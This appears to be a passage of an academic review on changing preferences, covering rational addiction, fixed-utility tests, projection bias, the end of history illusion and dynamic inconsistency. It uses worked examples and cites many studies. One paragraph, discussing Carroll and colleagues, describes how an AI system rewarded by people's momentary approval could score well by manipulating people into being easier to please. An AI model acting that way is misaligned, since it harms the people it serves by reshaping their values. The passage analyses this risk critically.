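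Heroin works the other way. The commodity is euphoria, and after each experience of it, the next takes more heroin to produce. Suppose a user starts with 10 units of euphoria from 10 doses, and later needs two doses per unit. If he cuts back only to 8 units, he takes 16 doses, so he uses more heroin and gets less euphoria. If he cuts back to 4 units, he takes 8 doses, and his use falls. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because users' demand for euphoria falls little when each unit takes more heroin, whereas most people assume that addiction makes the demand unresponsive.

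They treat advertising and fashion similarly. An advertisement changes what buyers believe they will get from a product, whether or not the belief is true. Fashionable clothes give people social distinction, and people replace the clothes when that stops, but their wish for distinction is constant.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988) developed the heroin case into a full model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. Utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where y is consumption of everything except the addictive good, c is current consumption of the addictive good and S is the stock of past consumption. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If someone consumes 2 units per period and δ is 0.4, the stock approaches 5, where the amount that fades each period (0.4 × 5) equals the amount added.

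With a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes any given amount of the good less satisfying, which is the effect known as tolerance. It also makes one more unit worth more. A simple formula with both effects, for amounts of up to 6 units and leaving out y, is:

u = 6c − c²/2 + cS/2 − 3S − S²/4

Suppose that each unit costs the person 4 in forgone utility. The table shows what is left after subtracting that cost.

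| Stock of past consumption | No units | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| S = 4 | −16 | −10 | −8 |

A person who ignores the future chooses 2 units when the stock is 0 and 4 units when it is 4. The formula is the same in both cases, but he consumes twice as much in the second and is worse off.

A person who looks ahead also counts the harm that today's consumption will do later, and this harm grows with the stock. Past consumption then raises present consumption only if the added desire outweighs the added future cost. For formulas of this kind, and with an interest rate equal to the person's discount rate σ, Becker and Murphy derive the condition

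(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where a is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of one more unit of the good, and b is the rate at which the harm from the stock accelerates. In the formula above both are ½, so the condition is σ + 2δ > 1. With δ at 0.4, it holds for someone who discounts the future at 30% per period but not for someone who discounts it at 5%. This fits Becker and Murphy's view that people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions.

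In the model, people with the same utility function can also end up consuming very different amounts. When an addiction is strong, there can be a threshold stock below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises to a high level. A period of stress, such as fighting in a war, can push someone over the threshold, and he may stay addicted after the stress ends.

Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that smoking per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on its dangers in 1964, which suggests that many smokers took distant harm into account. Their theory also predicts that people will smoke less today if they expect cigarettes to cost more next year, because smoking less now will make it easier to smoke less then. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this prediction was fragile, but it also found strong evidence that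 consumption dropped in months when a US state had passed a cigarette tax increase that had not yet taken effect. These results count against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but they do not show that smokers' tastes are fixed, since a smoker who expected his tastes to change could also cut down in advance.

Becker and Murphy deny that their model only redescribes changing preferences. In rival theories, two personalities fight for control, and the one that wants to quit drinking might join Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person's present and future choices all belong to one consistent plan, a difference we can use as a test.

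### A test for absorption

Let U₀ be the agent's initial utility function over whole histories. Let h be what has happened so far, and let x and y be two possible continuations. U₀ accounts for a later change in preference only if, after every history h, the agent prefers x to y exactly when U₀(h, x) is greater than U₀(h, y). When the continuations are uncertain, we compare the expected values of U₀ given what the agent has learned. U₀ therefore accounts for the change when someone comes to want the left-hand of two lottery tickets after hearing that it will win.

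A fixed utility can also describe satiation. Suppose a woman values an orange at 4 and an apple at 5, less 0.4 for each apple she has already eaten that week. Five apples from Monday to Friday are worth 5 + 4.6 + 4.2 + 3.8 + 3.4 = 21. Adding an orange on Saturday gives 25, and adding a sixth apple gives 24. On Monday she already ranks five apples and an orange above six apples, and on Saturday she prefers the orange by the same margin, because both totals include the same 21 for the earlier days. Discounting by a constant factor doesn't change the order either.

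The smoker in the table also passes the test if he and his earlier self add up utility by the same formula. His earlier self may have dreaded reaching a stock of 4, but agrees that 4 units would be the best choice at that point. A person can therefore pass the test even if his earlier self doesn't welcome the change.

A student with no religion is saving money to found a science library, but he knows he might one day convert and join a monastery. His initial utility function, U₀, assigns 10 to the history in which he saves, converts and still founds the library, and 2 to the one in which he saves, converts and gives the money to the monastery. Years later he converts, without learning anything that would have favoured the monastery by his old standards, and gives the monastery all the money. He fails the test because, after saving and converting, he prefers the continuation that U₀ ranks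 lower.

Describing the outcome more fully doesn't help, because the outcomes U₀ ranks already include the conversion. The man gives his money away only once, and a single function must assign that gift one number, even though a defender of fixed utility might list "a gift to the monastery, as the student sees it" and "a gift to the monastery, as the convert sees it" as separate outcomes.

One function could still match everything he does, as long as the student never can act on his view of the later gift. If the student signs a binding deed in favour of the library and the convert then tries to revoke it, no single ranking of the histories explains both acts. In a famous case of this kind, Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman binds himself as a young man to give away land that he expects to want later.

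The same conversion can also pass if a second student wants his money to support whatever he most sincerely believes in at the time, even if that turns out to be a monastery. The two men could have identical bank records. They differ in what each thought, before converting, about a life in which he converted, and we would normally have to ask them to learn this.

### The charge of triviality

If a theorist may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, she can reconcile any behaviour with a fixed utility function, so requiring preferences to be transitive rules out no behaviour. Suppose someone picks an apple over a pear, a pear over an orange and an orange over an apple. These choices seem to violate transitivity, but they no longer do if we count "an orange when the alternative was an apple" and "an orange when the alternative was a pear" as different outcomes.

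The philosopher John Broome used the problem of how to distinguish outcomes to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that standard decision theory assumes that outcomes are already described in every respect relevant to the agent. On this view, we may separate the two oranges only if the difference matters to her. This restores some content to the theory, but we need to know what she cares about before we can apply it.

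*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when an AI system serves people whose evaluations change, the problem can always be rewritten with a fixed reward, once we have chosen a standard for judging the whole course of events. The rewritten problem keeps a complete record of everything that happens, including the person's changing states of mind, and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is whatever number the chosen standard assigns to the record. This works equally well whether the standard is wise or absurd, so the existence of a fixed function is no evidence that anyone's values stayed the same.

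Stigler and Becker partly anticipated the charge. They called their hypothesis trivial, because it merely recommends applying standard economics as widely as possible, but they also called it "a demanding challenge". It has content because it allows only prices and incomes to explain a change in behaviour. However, economists can loosen that rule. Becker and Murphy's first equation implied that all teenagers who had never smoked had a stock of zero. To avoid this, they let life events add to the stock, so that it can grow without any consumption. The addition is plausible, but it makes the model harder to refute. Strohmaier and Messerli quote Richard Bradley's reply to Stigler and Becker that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace.

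The absorption test is less vulnerable because it uses the agent's ranking from before the change, which we cannot adjust afterwards. It can fail, as it does for the first student.

### Does the formula describe a mind?

Strohmaier and Messerli also object that different models can fit the same behaviour, so a good fit does not show that a person's preferences were stable. They take preferences to be mental states, and because heroin interferes with the brain, they would be surprised if heavy use left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect similar effects from growing up and from pregnancy, and point out that Stigler and Becker give no reason to doubt these effects.

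This argument is weaker than it appears, because Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption, S, must also exist somewhere in the smoker's body. A change in his brain might therefore be a change in S rather than in the function u. To tell which, we would need to know how the brain stores each. Strohmaier and Messerli's point about complexity is more persuasive. Someone whose preferences never change would need attitudes to an enormous number of finely described outcomes, including many she has never thought about.

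Stigler and Becker could accept all of this, since they asked only which assumption was more productive for economists. These points matter more if we want to use the fixed function to decide what a person should do. The student has no obvious reason to follow a formula that someone else constructed from his choices afterwards.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that welfare economists sometimes confuse what causes a preference with what the preference is about. One of his two examples comes from the theory of changing tastes. A childhood in Spain may cause a man to prefer oranges, but it does not follow that he prefers "oranges after a Spanish childhood" to "apples after an English one", and he may have no view about that comparison. Including the cause in the description defines an outcome, but where that outcome falls in his ranking, if anywhere,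 depends on a further fact about him.

People can have such views, however. A woman may well prefer being a devoted mother to being contented and childless. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well‐being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) argues that the idea of preferences over situations whose description includes people's preferences makes more sense than its critics have held. If this is right, U₀ is coherent, though a particular person may have formed only part of it.

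### Whose evaluation counts

Carroll and colleagues consider a proposal for avoiding these difficulties and argue that it leaves the main question open. The proposal adds the person's state of mind to the model as another variable, like the weather or the contents of the fridge, so that the utility of an event depends on both the event and the state of mind.

On one reading, the proposal tells us to judge each moment by the person's state of mind at that moment. That is a substantive choice, and "Dynamic utility functions" considers it a poor one for an AI system, which could then score well by making people easier to please. Judging this way also ignores the objection most of us have now to a future in which somebody manipulates us and we are happy about it, because only our state of mind in that future would count. On the other reading, the proposal does not say which state of mind should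 judge which moment, so we still have to choose.

Carroll and colleagues think it debatable whether a person who does not want breakfast just after eating it has undergone a change in values. They note that current methods of learning people's preferences from their feedback tend to mix such effects with real changes. Under the absorption test, the breakfast case does not count as a change in values, because the person would already have said before eating that one breakfast was enough.

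### A standing wish to follow one's tastes

The best defense of fixed utility is that people always want to satisfy whatever tastes they have at the time. Armstrong suggests such a meta-preference. If someone holds it, U₀(h, x) is high whenever x suits the tastes that h has produced, and every later change of taste passes the test.

Pettigrew calls this approach the Unchanging Utility Solution in a 2018 draft of his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. In his example, a pension scheme offers a man named Erik a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, should he live that long, if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety. Pettigrew agrees with the solution that Erik should judge the trip by what he will enjoy at ninety. Erik values physical pleasure throughout, and only its sources change. Pettigrew compares him to someone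 who values purchasing power all week, but prefers £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the pound has fallen below the dollar in between.

The same reasoning explains why Pettigrew's brother was joking when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

It is harder to say what stays constant when someone's values change more deeply. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who is choosing whether to become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but expects that police work would make her value conformity much more. The most natural candidate for a constant value is getting what she endorses at the time. To compare the careers, we would score each moment in each career by how well it suits her values at that moment, then add up the scores.

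Pettigrew has two objections. Suppose conservation work would score 6 a year by Aneri's present values, while police work would score 6.2 by her future values but only 2 by her present ones. The sum favours police work, however much her values would have to change to gain the extra 0.2. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she values now. It is hard to see what it would mean to value something if a person would give up that value for a slightly better fit between their values and their work.

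The other objection concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she works on it, she will care a great deal about having written a novel and very little about the writing itself. Once she finishes, she will no longer care about having written one. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the sum counts against writing, yet Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write the novel. One could instead let the self at each moment evaluate the whole life, including the finished book. Pettigrew does not object to that version, but it is a special case of his own proposal to combine the values of a person's different selves, the case in which each self counts equally.

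The standing wish describes well how most people feel about ice cream and theme parks. But the first student had no such wish about his savings, and Aneri may have none about conformity. Attributing it to them anyway would assume that their values are fixed, which is the point in dispute.

Pettigrew also considers someone who says her present utilities already include all the weight she wants to give to her values at other times. He grants that this would be correct if utilities only represented her overall preferences. But he takes values to be real features of a person, so he distinguishes the local utilities that represent her values at each time from the global utilities she should use to decide. Even if Aneri's global utility function never changed, she would still have to decide how much weight it should give to her present liking for self-direction and how much to the liking for conformity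 she would have as a police officer.

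## How well people foresee changes in their own tastes and values

Anyone who plans around satiation or a later change of values has to predict what they will want. In *Predicting a changing taste*, Kahneman and Snell (1992) distinguish three kinds of utility: decision utility, the value that guides a choice; experienced utility, how good the result feels when it comes; and predicted utility, how good the person expects it to feel. Someone who predicts badly can get what she chose and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed something she turned down.

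Kahneman and Snell asked people to predict how a week of daily exposure would change their liking for a food and a short piece of music. The food was ice cream in a pilot study and plain yogurt in the main one. The most common prediction was that liking would fall. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, report that participants liked the yogurt more on the seventh day than on the first, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected.

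Individuals differed a great deal, and the changes they predicted had little or no correlation with the changes that followed. This lack of correlation is a bigger problem for planning than the average error. If everyone overestimated boredom by the same amount, they could correct for it, but a person who expected to tire of yogurt quickly was hardly more likely to do so than anyone else.

### Choosing too much variety

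In one experiment from Itamar Simonson's 1990 paper, *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, people chose three snacks, one for each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% took three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day. The gap alone doesn't show which group chose badly, because people can have good reasons to want variety.

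Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 undergraduate classes that met weekly, offering them six kinds of snack. Of the 56 students who chose in advance, 25 took three different snacks, compared with 3 of the 41 who chose week by week.

Students might reasonably have chosen the extra variety because they were unsure or curious about the snacks. To test this, the researchers let one group taste all six before choosing and promised another group samples of everything straight after choosing. Neither group chose significantly less variety. Another group chose weekly with its earlier choices in view and repeated itself almost as often as the students who chose weekly without seeing theirs, which suggests that those students weren't repeating snacks merely because they forgot what they had eaten.

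The clearest evidence that the advance choosers made a mistake comes from their own later answers. Read and Loewenstein asked these students, when their second and third snacks arrived, whether they would now prefer something else, although nobody could switch. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 would have changed at least one snack, and 31 of these wanted less variety than they had ordered. If students had changed their minds at random, variety would have tended to increase, because each had five other snacks to move to.

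Read and Loewenstein attribute part of the error to time contraction, the tendency to treat a long interval as if it were short. Among students who took two of one snack and one of another, 65% of those who chose in advance had the single snack in the middle, compared with 28% of those who chose weekly. A person would choose that order if she expected to be tired of her favourite after one week but to want it again after two.

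In a further experiment, 122 graduate students chose hypothetical snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Those who answered about days first chose an average of 2.32 kinds of snack for the days and 1.90 for the weeks. Those who answered about weeks first chose 2.17 kinds for the weeks, almost as many as they then chose for the days. People seem to know that satiation fades, but they use this knowledge mainly when something draws their attention to the interval between snacks. When 61 students chose real snacks, the difference between the groups was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

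People apparently tend to diversify whenever they make several choices together, so part of the effect doesn't come from predicting future tastes. On Halloween 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children two similar kinds of chocolate bar. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each kind. Of 25 children who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, only 12 ended up with both kinds. No child had time to eat the first bar before choosing the second, so satiation can't explain the difference.

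Whether variety is a mistake depends on how close together the experiences are. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, had 106 people listen to either their favourite song nine times or a random nine-song mix of their top three. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played without a break, but enjoyed the repeated favourite more when there was a one-minute gap between songs. In a second experiment, 70 students chose ten pieces of classical music. Those who chose in advance picked more variety than those who chose as they went along, and enjoyed the music less, but only when there were two-minute gaps between the pieces.

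Predictions can also change later choices. Read and Loewenstein asked one group of students to choose a first snack and predict their next two choices. These students predicted more variety than the weekly choosers wanted, but they later chose about as much variety as they had predicted, without being reminded of their predictions. Read and Loewenstein suggest that the students treated their predictions as plans.

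### Projection bias

In the snack experiments people expected too much change, but with hunger and illness they usually expect too little. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people understand the direction in which their tastes will change and underestimate the size of the change. They express projection bias as a mixture of future and present taste:

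ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − π) u(c, s) + π u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state she will be in at the time, s′ is her present state and ũ is the utility she predicts. The weight π ranges from 0, if she predicts perfectly, to 1, if she expects her tastes to stay as they are. Suppose a pizza gives a woman a utility of 10 when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. If she is hungry now, will be full later and has a π of 0.25, she predicts a utility of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

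Read and van Leeuwen tested this with office workers in a 1998 study, *Predicting Hunger*. The workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. They also made the choice at one of these two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
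| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

We can estimate π if we assume that the choices of workers whose present and future hunger matched reflect people's true preferences. Hungry workers who expected to be full chose an unhealthy snack 42% of the time, 16 points more than the 26% among workers who were full both times. The two matched groups differ by 52 points, so π is about 16/52, or 0.31. The same calculation for full workers who expected to be hungry gives 0.42. Both figures are rough because they are based on shares of people, not utilities. *Predicting Hunger* suggests that people start from what they want now and adjust for the expected change, and the results are consistent with their adjusting too little. Lack of experience is an unlikely explanation, since everyone gets hungry every day.

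People also underestimate how well they will adapt to lasting changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated the quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56. Patients might use the scale differently, but a study that followed the same people over a year found a similar error. People waiting for a kidney transplant overestimated how good life would be if they got one and how bad it would be if they didn't. Noise may be an exception, because people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

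Economists have used weather to look for projection bias in real purchases. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) estimate that a buyer is 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day she ordered it. The effect is small, but a return is useful evidence because the buyer has rejected her own earlier choice. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* used more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars depend heavily on the weather at the time of purchase.

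Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance ticket orders for an outdoor cinema, point out that people may expect present conditions to continue, or may pay more attention to some features of a product because of those conditions. A man who buys a convertible on a sunny day may therefore have predicted his tastes correctly but expected too much sunshine. This problem matters less for the hunger experiment, because the workers could use the time of day to predict how hungry they would be.

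Baucells and Sarin used their model of satiation and habit to calculate how much worse off projection bias would leave a shopper. She has 100 units to divide between two goods for the next ten days and starts with no satiation. The first good causes satiation and a weak habit, while the second causes neither. In this version, π is the weight she gives to her present satiation level when she predicts later ones.

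| π | Satiating good bought | Other good bought | Utility she predicts | Utility she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.25 | 29 | 71 | 18.7 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| 0.75 | 39 | 61 | 20.2 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 22.4 | 17.0 |

A shopper with a π of 1 buys twice as much of the satiating good as she should. She overestimates her utility by 5.4, but her choice reduces it by only 1.2, or about 7%. At a π of 0.5, the loss is almost zero. These figures depend on the parameters that Baucells and Sarin chose, but they show that a large error in prediction can lead to a small loss.

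The loss can be larger when people choose when to buy. Loewenstein and colleagues note that a shopper with only one chance to buy a durable good is as likely to pass up a worthwhile purchase as to make a bad one. If she can return to the shop many times, she will tend to buy on a day when she wants the item more than usual, and a purchase is harder to undo than to make.

### Changes in values over ten years

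Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a popular television show. They asked some participants how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. They compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, since both cover the same decade of life.

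In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. They also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or expected to give ten years later. People predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the previous decade. This gap, which the researchers call the end of history illusion, was smaller at older ages but remained among those over 50. They found the same pattern for personality, with 7,519 people, and for preferences such as favourite foods and hobbies, with 7,130.

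The gap could also arise if people exaggerate how much they have changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In their own sample, the agreement between present and remembered personality was 0.51, and between present and predicted personality it was 0.65. This suggests people remembered roughly the right amount of change and predicted too little. However, the survey used a different personality questionnaire, and the researchers had no such comparison for values.

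In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, the journalist Christian Jarrett (2013) raises the further objection that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If a man is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less, his best guess for his future score is his present score, which the study would count as a prediction of no change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, and again people predicted less change than they reported. But the researchers did not repeat this check for values.

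The study of preferences has a similar weakness, because participants predicted only whether each favourite would be the same or different. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, a well-informed person will answer "the same" for all five, while people looking back will report two changes on average. The researchers used these questions because people remember their old favourites well, so the results are good evidence that faulty memory doesn't explain the gap, but weaker evidence that people predict badly.

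Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 170 people how much they would pay for a concert ticket. One group would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. The other group would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform next week. Jarrett replies that the second group knew things the first could not, such as whether the band's later albums were any good.

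Studies that follow the same people over time do not depend on memory, but they have not settled the dispute. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of survey data from 2,390 American adults with an average age of 55. They concluded that most people predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson analysed the same data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and concluded that people systematically underestimate change.

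Busseri and Harris (2020) trace the disagreement to whether one counts the direction of a change or only its size. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with life at 7, expects an 8 and ends up at 5. She expected a rise of one point but her rating fell by two, so she underestimated the size of the change and got its direction wrong. Both analyses can be correct, but only the analysis by size tests whether people expect to stay the same. Neither measures changes in values, since a person's satisfaction with life can fall while her values stay the same.

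None of these studies measures value drift in the strict sense, because a person's ratings can change in ways that follow from her earlier values. Someone who rates security higher after having children may have planned to give it more weight once she had them. Ratings are also weak evidence of whether people keep costly commitments, such as a promise to give away a tenth of their income. A person may keep rating generosity highly after she has stopped giving, or she may stop giving because she has lost her job.

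### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Loewenstein and colleagues write that virtually all the evidence they know of on mispredicted tastes fits projection bias, except possibly the evidence on noise, but the yogurt and snack results do not fit it. In their formula, the predicted change is 1 − π times the actual change, so when π is between 0 and 1, people predict a change in the right direction that is too small. The formula would need a π below 0 to describe a person who expects more satiation than she will feel, and a π above 1 to describe one who expects to like yogurt less but comes to like it more.

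The best explanation is that people make two different mistakes. The hungry office workers knew they would be full, but underestimated how this would affect their tastes. The students who chose snacks in advance seem to have misjudged what state they would be in, since they chose as if they would still be tired of last week's snack. Galak and colleagues' results support this, because the excess variety disappeared when there was no interval for people to underestimate.

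How easily people can imagine a change may also affect their predictions. People know that repetition can be boring, but few have a clear picture of how their values will develop. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that when people find a change hard to imagine, they wrongly conclude that it is unlikely. This would explain why people expect too much boredom and too little change in their values, although none of these experiments tested the two errors together.

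Both mistakes can affect the same purchase. Baucells and Sarin suggest that skiers buy too many passes at the start of the season because they are eager to ski and don't foresee that they will tire of it. But a skier who imagines her ten days on the slopes as closer together than they will be would buy too few. We can't tell from the theory which mistake will be larger.

### Advice that depends on predicted preferences

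Most predictions of feelings are reasonably accurate, according to *Predicting Future Feelings*. People know, for example, that they will feel bad if they lose their job or fail an exam. Advice is therefore fairly safe if it depends only on whether a feeling will be good or bad, and less safe if it depends on how strong the feeling will be.

Whether it is better to plan repeated pleasures in advance depends on the time between them. In Baucells and Sarin's example of ten dinners, planning ahead was better than choosing each evening, because a fifth of the satiation lasted until the next day. Little satiation seems to last from one weekly snack to the next, so it is better to choose each snack on the day. Read and Loewenstein still recommend choosing items together when they affect each other, as wine and food do, or when a momentary desire conflicts with a long-term goal.

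People can also improve some predictions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when researchers prompted healthy people to think about adaptation, their estimates of what life with an illness is like moved closer to those of patients. The hunger results suggest that choosing next week's afternoon snack in the afternoon also helps.

It is less clear that people should always replace their decision utility with a better estimate of experienced utility. Robson and Samuelson (2010) argue in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* that natural selection could favour a mismatch between the two. In their model, the brain can produce only a limited range of pleasure, and people make mistakes when two options feel almost equally good.

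For example, suppose pleasure runs from 0 to 100 and a person can't reliably detect differences below 1. If this scale covers every outcome from 0 to 1,000 units of food, two options 5 units apart differ by only 0.5 in pleasure. If the scale adjusts after an earlier success to cover only outcomes from 450 to 550, the same options differ by 5, and the person can choose well between them. But someone who foresaw the adjustment would know that success would soon feel ordinary, and would have less reason to work for it. In the model, people who don't foresee the adjustment leave more offspring.

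This offers a possible explanation but doesn't test it. If it is right, people's mispredictions serve reproduction rather than enjoyment, so decision utility is a poor guide to how they will feel. But people can want things for other reasons. Someone may accept a less enjoyable career because she thinks the work is important, and better information about her future enjoyment might not change her mind.

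Errors of prediction also affect choices between careers that would change a person's values. Suppose that Aneri, who may become a police officer, decides to give equal weight to her present values and to those she would have in the police. If she predicts her future values with a π of 0.4, then 40% of her prediction consists of her present values. Her present values therefore receive 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the total weight, and her future values receive only 0.3. The 0.4 comes from the hunger experiment, and the right figure for values could be quite different. Aneri could ask police officers how they feel about conformity, but the yogurt study suggests that she might not change as they did. Some experiences may also have a value that nobody can know beforehand.

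## Planning when a later self will disagree

Even a person who predicts her later preferences perfectly may not carry out the plan she thinks best. Dynamic inconsistency occurs when a later self, with no new information, rejects the plan an earlier self judged best. It can arise from the passage of time alone, without any change in what a person enjoys.

### Inconsistency from discounting

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a consumer who is free to reconsider her plan will keep to it if everything turns out as she expected. That depends on why she gives different weights to different dates. She may value champagne on 26 September more than on other days because it is her birthday, and that reason is as strong in January as in August. But she may care less about a date because it is far away, and then the weight she gives it changes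 as the date approaches.

Suppose a woman has 210 units of consumption to spread over three periods. She weights the present period at 1, the next at 0.6 and the one after at 0.5. Because her utility in each period is the logarithm of what she consumes, her best plan divides the total in proportion to the weights, giving 100, 60 and 50 units. When the second period arrives, its weight rises to 1 and the third period's weight to 0.6. The best division of her remaining 110 units is now 68.75 and 41.25, so she abandons the plan, even though her tastes are the same and nothing has surprised her. Strotz called people who never notice this pattern in themselves spendthrifts.

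She would keep to the plan if the relative weight of two dates stayed the same as both came closer. Write λ(n) for the weight on a date n periods away, with λ(0) = 1. In the first period, she compares the third period with the second using the ratio λ(2)/λ(1). In the second period, she compares the same two dates using λ(1)/λ(0). The ratios are equal only if λ(2) = λ(1)². The same reasoning applies to every later pair of dates, so in general

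λ(n) = kⁿ

where k is the weight on the next period. This is exponential discounting, which the discounted utility model assumes. If the woman's weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.25, she would plan to consume 120, 60 and 30 units, and after the first period she would still want to divide the remaining 90 into 60 and 30.

Strotz extended the result to cases where utility depends on past consumption in complicated ways, as long as the utility function doesn't depend on the date when the person judges the plan. Therefore, if the discount factor is constant, satiation and habit as modeled in Baucells and Sarin's equations don't make plans inconsistent.

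Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that their upbringing teaches them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. Galperti and Strulovici argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (2013) that time inconsistency can instead come from thinking ahead thoroughly. On their view, a forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being in every future period, and that well-being already includes her concern for the periods after it.

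For example, suppose that on any day a woman gives her well-being a weight of 0.4 for the next day and 0.16 for the day after. On Monday, Wednesday's pleasures count twice. They get 0.16 directly and another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 because they matter to her well-being on Tuesday, for a total of 0.32. Tuesday's pleasures get 0.4, so on Monday a pleasure on Wednesday is worth 0.8 times as much as the same pleasure on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, the Wednesday pleasure is worth only 0.4 times as much as the same pleasure that day. Her weights on well-being are exponential, but her weights on pleasures are not, so her plans are inconsistent.

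### The potential addict

In Strotz's problem, a person's tastes can stay the same while the weight they give to each date shifts. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond gave an example in which the tastes themselves reverse. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes it as a two-step choice. A man first decides whether to try an addictive drug. If he tries it, he then decides whether to stop or continue.

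Before trying a drug, the potential addict in Hammond's example would most like to try it and then stop. Abstaining is his second choice and addiction his last. Once he has tried it, he can no longer abstain, and he prefers addiction to stopping. He fails the absorption test because this reverses his original ranking of the two. In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, by contrast, a smoker's earlier self agrees with his later choices.

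Where he ends up depends on how he deals with the reversal.

| Chooser | Reasoning before the first dose | Outcome | Place in his original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | "I will try it and then stop" | Addiction | Third |
| Sophisticated | "If I try it, I won't want to stop" | Abstaining | Second |
| Resolute | "I will try it, and I will stop because I decided to" | Trying and stopping | First |

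The naive chooser ignores the coming change in his preferences and picks whatever looks best at each step. The objection is that he ends up with the outcome he ranked last, when he could have abstained.

But ignoring a change doesn't always make a difference. If the woman with 210 units had foreseen that she would revise her plan, she would still have consumed 100 units in the first period. With logarithmic utility, dividing the remainder poorly lowers its value by the same amount whatever its size, so foreseeing the poor division would give her no reason to save more or less. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same result, which a utility function with unchanging tastes can represent. In this example, fixed weights of 1, 0.6875 and 0.4125 on the three periods would produce the same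 consumption, so an observer who saw only her spending could not tell that she had ever planned anything else.

A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He predicts what he would do after trying the drug, rules out any plan he would not follow, and then picks the best of the rest. Strotz called this strategy consistent planning. It keeps the man from addiction, but he misses the outcome he most wants, which only his own later choice prevents. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, makes a similar complaint about the standard theory of rational choice. He argues that under this theory, people who could benefit from treating shared rules as binding have to settle for second best.

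Sophistication also depends on good predictions. A man with strong projection bias may believe he will still want to stop, and then become addicted despite reasoning carefully.

### Binding oneself

A sophisticated chooser can sometimes do better by removing the later choice. Strotz called this precommitment. He took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

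Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, returns to the story and describes the options as different sailors see them. The sailors who died thought they were choosing between a direct route and a detour. A better-informed sailor knows that anyone who hears the Sirens will want to stay and die, so he takes the detour and arrives late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about two further options. Everyone on the ship can block their ears with wax, or everyone but Odysseus can do so while he listens from the mast.

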